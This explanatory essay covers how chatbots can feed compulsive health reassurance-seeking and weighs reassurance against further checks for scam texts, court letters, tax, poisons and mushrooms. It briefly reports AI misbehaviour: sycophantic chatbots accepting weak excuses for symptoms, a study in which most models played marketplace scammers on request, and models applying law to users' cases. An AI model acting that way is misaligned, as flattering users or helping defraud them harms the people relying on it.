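Health anxiety is excessive worry about being or becoming ill. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause distress, and the person performs repeated acts, called compulsions, to relieve it. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share of people who have OCD at some point in their lives at 1% to 3%. Asking for reassurance can become a compulsion, and it works like this:

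1. The person notices something, such as a skipped heartbeat, and thinks it could be a heart attack.
2. They become afraid, and check their pulse or ask somebody.
3. The answer calms them, which makes them more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the end of something unpleasant.
4. A doubt returns. Perhaps they described it badly, or the doctor missed something.
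5. They ask again.

*Illness Anxiety Disorder*, a review of research on the condition, explains why the fear persists after repeated reassurance. People who always check never find out that they would have been fine without checking, so they credit the checking with keeping them safe. *Illness anxiety disorder*, an interview study, cites earlier work in which people with severe health anxiety consulted another doctor when their symptoms continued after the previous doctor had reassured them.

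Exposure and response prevention, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), is meant to break the link between the fear and the checking. The person deliberately faces the trigger and then resists the compulsion. Someone who fears palpitations might, once a doctor has confirmed that exercise is safe, climb stairs until their heart pounds and then not take their pulse or ask anyone about it. With practice, the fear fades without checking or reassurance, and the person learns to tolerate uncertainty.

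Exposure and response prevention and certain antidepressants are well-established treatments for OCD. There is much less evidence on searching for symptoms. *Googling and health anxiety in older age* describes one woman whose therapist treated her symptom searches as part of the problem. After 12 sessions, her anxiety scores had fallen below the clinical range, but a single case can't show how often this works.

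### Repeated questions to chatbots

No trial appears to have tested whether chatbots make compulsive reassurance-seeking worse. Friends get tired of the same question and doctors have limited hours, but a chatbot will answer at any time, as often as the person asks. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a theoretical paper, predicts that chatbots will worsen reassurance-seeking most in conditions where the person needs somebody else's answer to feel better.

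In the largest survey, which covered nearly 100,000 young adults, those who asked AI about health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety, according to the University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026). The survey can't show whether asking AI causes anxiety, because anxious people may simply ask more. Research on older tools suggests that the effect depends on the user. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with little health anxiety felt relieved. In another study it cites, more than half of symptom-checker users had clinically relevant health anxiety.

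More direct accounts come from small and selective sources. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed just over 25 online posts about compulsions involving AI. Many of the posters knew they were performing a compulsion and asked how to stop. One had switched from asking friends to asking ChatGPT, and wrote, "I think my friends think I'm better since I stopped annoying them". An article from *The Atlantic*, reposted by HEAL Security, describes a man who stopped and then relapsed for a while. Its writer also spoke to four therapists, all of whom had clients using chatbots this way.

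Clinicians have written about the pattern too. In *A transdiagnostic model for how general purpose AI chatbots can perpetuate OCD*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) argue that chatbots reinforce avoidance, and propose changes for users, clinicians and developers. *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy* (Saini and Bailen, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece, describes users who ask about the same symptom repeatedly and get calm, plausible answers each time. The mechanism fits what psychologists know about reassurance, so it is probably real. But posts and clinics reveal only the people who have trouble, and nobody knows what share of worried users they represent.

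### Another test, or no answer

Recommending a test to someone in this cycle of seeking reassurance can be a stronger form of the empty reassurance it is meant to avoid. A normal result brings relief only until the person wonders what the test missed. The trials of tests ordered for reassurance found no clear effect on worry, even among ordinary patients.

Repeated tests also produce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people with palpitations have had normal tests, and 2 of them have a dangerous heart rhythm that the tests missed. Repeating a test with 90% specificity finds at most those 2 and wrongly flags about 100 others. If the test's errors are independent, 65% of healthy people who take it ten times will have at least one abnormal result. To an anxious person, each of those results seems to justify the checking.

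Refusing to discuss the symptom is no safer. Anxious people fall ill like everyone else, and a normal test result does little to rule out a disease that starts next year. Frequent questions can also be a sign of an undiagnosed illness. Many UK patients whose cancer was found in an emergency had already seen a GP at least three times. An advisor that treated repeated questions as proof of anxiety would have dismissed some of them.

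### The tenth question about palpitations

Suppose a user has had palpitations for months. A doctor has examined them, and a heart tracing, a 24-hour recording and blood tests were all normal. They have since asked a chatbot nine times whether their heart is all right, and now ask again, with no new symptoms. A chatbot that can see the earlier conversations might answer:

> This is the tenth time you've asked about these palpitations since your tests, and nothing you've told me has changed. Another answer from me would probably reassure you for only an hour or two, so I don't want to go through it again. You and your doctor agreed that fainting, chest pain or breathlessness would be a reason to look again. If none of those has happened, I suggest leaving this until your appointment on Thursday and telling your doctor how often you've been checking.

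The user then writes, "I did faint this morning, but I'd skipped breakfast. Just tell me it's fine." The chatbot should now change its advice completely:

> Fainting is new, and your earlier tests can't explain it. You need to go to an emergency department now, even if you feel better. Don't drive yourself. Call an ambulance if you faint again, have chest pain, struggle to breathe or still have palpitations. The missed breakfast may turn out to be the cause, but someone needs to check your heart first.

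The CARE-BENCH paper by Hua and colleagues notes that the Mayo Clinic lists fainting among the emergency warning signs for dizziness. Fainting with palpitations deserves at least as much caution, because a dangerous heart rhythm can cause both. The user's 24-hour recording was normal, but they didn't faint that day, so it is weak evidence about what their heart did this morning.

With the numbers above, the chance of a dangerous rhythm was 2 in 1,000 before the user fainted, well below the 1% threshold used earlier for sending the dizzy user to hospital. Suppose 1 of the 2 people with a dangerous rhythm faints, and so do 25 of the other 998. Then the chance that someone who has fainted has a dangerous rhythm is 1 in 26, or nearly 4%.

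A chatbot could be too agreeable and accept the missed breakfast as an explanation, as the chatbots in SIM-UT accepted similar ones. Or it could be too strict, having learned to treat every message from this user as anxiety, and miss the faint. If the user had written only "I felt faint", the chatbot should ask whether they passed out. But this user has said they did, so it doesn't need to ask anything more before sending them to hospital.

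### Support for the proposed responses

The chatbot's reply to the tenth question combines three proposals, and nobody appears to have tested whether any of them reduces checking or how much disease they might miss.

A chatbot needs memory across conversations to notice repetition. The podcast Code & Cure, in discussing Golden and Aboujaoude's paper, suggests that chatbots should detect repetitive loops of reassurance and decline to continue them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's finding that users' earlier chats often changed how safe an answer looked lends some indirect support. But OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, and a user can avoid detection by switching to another chatbot. Some people will also object to software that keeps count of their worries. The safest use of the count is to change how the chatbot responds to a question the user has asked before, without making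 it less ready to take a new symptom seriously.

The idea of naming the pattern comes from therapy, which usually begins by explaining the cycle. In a case published in JMIR, a teenager spent about three hours a day checking his skin for cancer. His treatment goals included learning how reassurance keeps the cycle going, but he also had a therapist and a programme of exposure. The people in *Reassurance Robots* could already name their compulsion and still couldn't stop, so a chatbot that only points it out will probably achieve little. It could do more by helping the user put off the next check, or by suggesting treatment. It shouldn't tell users they have OCD, since it can't diagnose that from a count of messages.

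Agreeing in advance on what would count as new evidence has the best rationale. It is safety-netting for someone who finds it hard to stop looking, and it applies the rule that only information that could change the decision is worth gathering. It also helps against sycophancy, because the chatbot can compare the user's message with a list they agreed on when the user was calmer. The list would include fainting, for example, but not a bad feeling.

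The list can itself prompt more checking, since a person who reads that breathlessness matters may start testing their breathing every hour. A doctor who knows the patient should therefore help to write it, keep it short and favour events that are hard to miss, such as fainting, over sensations that anyone can find by looking for them. The list should also include a general entry, such as "anything sudden and severe", because no list covers every illness.

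## The same choice in law, money, fraud and household safety

People also ask chatbots about worries outside medicine, such as a text message from the bank, a letter from a court or a mushroom they have just picked. The advisor can again either reassure the user or recommend gathering evidence, but the evidence is often much easier to get than a blood test and sometimes far more conclusive.

| Problem | Cheap evidence | Cost of waiting | Who can help |
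|---|---|---|---|
| Message from a "bank" | A call to the number on the bank card | Missed payments, if the account really is frozen | The bank's fraud team |
| Court or official letter | The date on the letter | Possibly the whole case, once the deadline passes | A lawyer or a legal aid organisation |
| Savings or tax decision | The current rule on the government's website | Usually small, except near a filing date | The tax office or a financial adviser |
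| Possible poison | The label or a sample, and a call to a poison centre | Some poisons do damage before symptoms start | The poison centre, or an ambulance if the person is unwell |
| Possible carbon monoxide | A detector reading | Death, possibly during sleep | The fire service |
| Sick pet | A call to a vet's practice | Depends on the illness, as with people | The vet, or an insurer's helpline |

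### A message about a frozen bank account

Suppose a user pastes in a text message claiming their bank account is frozen and they must follow a link to unlock it. The advisor could say the message looks genuine, tell the user to ignore it, or tell them to check with the bank through another channel.

Let p be the chance that the message is a scam. In this invented example, obeying a scam message costs £2,000 on average, ignoring a genuine one costs £200 in missed payments and fees, and calling the bank takes £5 worth of the user's time. The expected cost is £2,000 × p if the advisor says "it looks genuine", £200 × (1 − p) if it says "ignore it", and £5 if it recommends calling the bank.

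| Chance of a scam | "It looks genuine" | "Ignore it" | "Check with the bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2 | £200 | £5 |
| 1% | £20 | £198 | £5 |
| 10% | £200 | £180 | £5 |
| 50% | £1,000 | £100 | £5 |
| 90% | £1,800 | £20 | £5 |
| 99% | £1,980 | £2 | £5 |

Checking is the cheapest option whenever p is between 0.25% and 97.5%, so the advisor hardly needs to estimate p. This range is much wider than in the blood test example because the call costs little compared with the possible losses and because the bank knows the answer. Even if the user spent an hour on hold and the call cost £20, checking would still be cheapest between 1% and 90%.

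The check fails if the scammer controls it. If one user in 20 calls the number in the message by mistake, checking costs £5 plus £100 × p, and ignoring the message becomes cheaper once the chance of a scam exceeds 65%. So the advisor should say exactly which number to use:

> Don't follow the link or call any number in the message. Call your bank on the number printed on your card and ask whether there is a problem with your account. If you've already entered your details or sent money, call now and tell them that first.

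### When somebody shapes the evidence

Unlike a disease, a scammer deliberately misleads the user by writing the message, copying the logo and answering the user's questions. Suppose 80% of scam messages once contained obvious mistakes, compared with 5% of genuine ones. If a message had a 50% chance of being a scam before the user checked it for mistakes, finding none would have lowered that chance to 17%. If scammers now use AI and only 10% of their messages contain mistakes, finding none lowers it only to 49%.

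*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether AI models would play the seller in a marketplace scam that asks the buyer for an advance fee. Eight of the ten current models did so when asked, sometimes even after identifying it as a scam. Running the conversation cost a negligible amount compared with the $35 or $70 fee. A patient, well-written reply from a stranger is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the paper recommends treating any name or number given in the chat as unverified.

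*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a tool that looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses in each message, and uses evidence about them to decide whether the message is a scam. But *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) argues that a label isn't enough, since software can't detect most attacks with certainty. Advice to call the bank still protects the user when the label is wrong. No one seems to have audited what everyday chatbots tell people about suspicious messages.

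### Letters with deadlines

Watchful waiting is a bad idea with a court letter. The lawsuit continues whether or not the recipient opens the letter, and unlike someone who is tired, the recipient learns nothing by waiting. An advisor should ask for the date on the letter before discussing whether the claim has merit.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues ran the largest test of chatbots in this field for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026). They took 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law, and turned each into a first-person story with three successive requests for help. Twenty-three models answered every request three times with the user's location and three times without it, and another model labelled the 26,910 responses.

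By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the responses gave legal advice, meaning they applied the law to the user's own situation. Although 81% recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation, only 61.5% did so firmly. Referral rates ranged from 96% for one of Google's small Gemma 2 models to 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest.

Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often. The evidence for this is weak, because randomly shuffling the models' release dates would produce a downward trend at least as strong about 8% of the time. There is clearer evidence of a drop within conversations, where referrals became less common between the first reply and the second in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. Someone who has just been told to see a lawyer may not need to be told again, but the later requests include drafting legal documents, where a mistake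 can be expensive.

Four attorneys also read ten conversations each and complained that the models didn't ask for essential facts. In a case about a car accident, models never asked about neurological injuries, although accident victims often "just focus on broken bones". When homeowners asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would have wanted to understand the homeowner's finances first, because delaying the sale helps only some people. Forty conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, and lawyers have an interest in people consulting lawyers. Still, the attorneys found much the same failure to ask as in CARE-BENCH.

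However, asking questions can be risky in legal matters. One chatbot asked an immigrant whether they had overstayed their visa and whether they had ever been arrested. What a client tells a lawyer is confidential, and a chatbot user doesn't have that protection. An AI advisor should therefore leave the most sensitive questions to a lawyer whenever it can give useful advice without the answers.

A referral to a lawyer is also useless to someone who can't pay for one. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release. For users who can't pay, the advisor should name a legal aid organisation and give a date to call by, rather than just saying "get legal advice soon". If legal aid takes a week to call back and the deadline is in ten days, the user has three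 days to make the call. If nobody can help in time, the advisor should at least explain how to ask the court for an extension.

### Savings, tax and consumer disputes

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and travel. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, usefulness and clear warnings. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The models tested are now more than a year old.

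Which? researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice the mistake and gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax rules. Looking up the limit takes a minute. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, and Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Gemini also didn't recommend getting legal advice before going to the small claims court.

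Chatbots are better at asking for a missing fact when it is obvious. When Which? asked five tools how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, all of them asked about the person's salary, and three also asked about the deposit. Writing about mortgages usually mentions income, so a model is unlikely to overlook it, but it could more easily miss a possible head injury after a car crash.

Waiting usually does little harm in money matters. A sound investment will probably still be available next week, and pressure to decide today is a sign of fraud. Tax deadlines are an exception, and the user is generally liable for any mistake. Flanagan, a writer at Which?, tested the UK tax authority's chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance, so they probably couldn't get a penalty cancelled by blaming its errors.

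### Poison centres and mushrooms

A call to a poison centre is one of the most useful steps in the table for the effort it takes. *Exposures and Suspected Intoxications to Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Agents in Children* analysed 11,996 consultations about children at an Italian centre between 2015 and 2021. In 69% of them, the toxicologists advised watching the child at home. Those parents got reassurance from someone who knew the substance and the dose, usually without a trip to hospital.

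But the service works only if people can get through. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) reports that calls to some poison centres in France have risen by as much as 140%. *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) links the increase to the arrival of Google's AI Overviews in the country. The examples in *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (AFP, 2026) include a yoghurt one day past its date and a salad with a slug in it. These are news reports, and the timing alone can't prove that AI caused the increase.

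Waits can grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose a centre has one phone line that is busy 45% of the time, and calls arrive at random and last ten minutes on average. The average wait is then about 8 minutes. If the number of calls doubles, the line is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about 90 minutes. A centre with several lines would cope better, but a call about a child who has swallowed drain cleaner would still have to wait behind calls about yoghurt a day past its date. A chatbot should answer the yoghurt question itself, since yoghurt that has stayed cold and smells normal is very unlikely to hurt anyone a day after its date. People with a real suspicion of poisoning should still call, as Yophy (2026) points out in *Google et ChatGPT*.

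An AI advisor might wrongly reassure someone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. France's food safety agency counted 700 mushroom poisonings between September and late October (Landais, 2026, *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*). French specialists suspect that people using AI to identify mushrooms are behind a jump in cases (Yang, 2026, *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*), but they haven't shown it.

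Quesma, a technology company, gave recent AI models 1,040 photos of edible and poisonous mushrooms and asked for the five most likely species. Even the most accurate models, two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, mistook about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible species. When shown a death cap, the models as a group named it correctly in only 46% of answers and gave an edible species in 17%. Dedicated apps aren't a safe alternative. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports on a study of 12 identification tools in which the best was wrong almost one time in seven.

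Suppose 10% of the mushrooms that people photograph are poisonous, and a model recognises 90% of the edible ones but mistakes 12% of the poisonous ones for edible. The answer "edible" then lowers the chance of poison from 10% to about 1.5%, or 1 in 70, which is still far too high for a meal. The advisor doesn't need better evidence, because the user can throw the mushrooms away and eat something else.

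Quesma's models had to reply with only a list of names, so the test measured identification, not advice. In *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), the Chinese fact-checking outlet 杭州辟谣 tried one mushroom photo on several AI tools, and all of them added a safety warning. The article also describes a man who ended up in intensive care after an AI tool told him his mushrooms weren't poisonous. A woman in Hong Kong threw away a seafood dish after AI identified a crab in it as highly toxic, and she would have lost only one dinner if the AI had been wrong.

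Someone who has eaten a mushroom that might be poisonous should call a poison centre immediately, even if they feel well, because death caps often cause no symptoms for six hours or more. They should also keep any leftovers to help identify the mushroom. *EAPCCT 2022 identification of mushrooms*, a study from Belgium's poison centre, found that mycologists helped the centre's experts identify mushrooms correctly.

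### Gas, carbon monoxide and sick pets

If a user reports a strong smell of gas, the advisor should not ask for more evidence. The user should leave without touching any switches and call the gas emergency line from outside. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so not smelling anything is no reassurance, and the simplest way to check for it is with a detector. If the user doesn't have one, the advisor can ask whether anyone else at home is unwell and whether the user feels better outdoors. If the dizzy user in the earlier examples answers yes to either question, carbon monoxide could be the cause, and they should get everyone out and call for help. This is standard safety advice, not a finding about chatbots.

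There is little research on how well chatbots judge whether a pet needs urgent care. *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* notes that few symptom checkers have been designed and tested for animals. In *Can ChatGPT Diagnose my Collapsing Dog?*, Abani, De Decker and colleagues gave ChatGPT the histories of 20 dogs with seizures or fainting, and it named the cause in 11. Naming the cause doesn't tell the owner whether to drive to the vet tonight. The British Veterinary Association recommends phoning a local practice, according to *To see or not to see the vet*. Some insurers also run free helplines, though only 11.2% of the dog owners in that study had used one.

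### Scoring advice without agreed levels of urgency

Medical researchers can count under-triage and over-triage because doctors broadly agree on what "emergency" and "routine" mean, even if they argue about particular cases. Law and money have no equivalent scale. Escher and colleagues recorded whether each response referred the user to a lawyer, but not whether the user needed one that day, that month or at all. An 81% referral rate could therefore be too high or too low. Which? combined accuracy, clarity and warnings into one score, so an overly calm answer and an overly alarming one could get the same score.

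A legal scale wouldn't be hard to draft. It could have four levels: act today, get help before the date on the letter, get help when convenient, and no help needed. Legal aid lawyers could sort a few hundred real letters into these levels and record how often they disagreed. Researchers could then measure how often chatbots reassure people about a letter that needs an answer by Friday, and how often they send people to a lawyer about junk mail.
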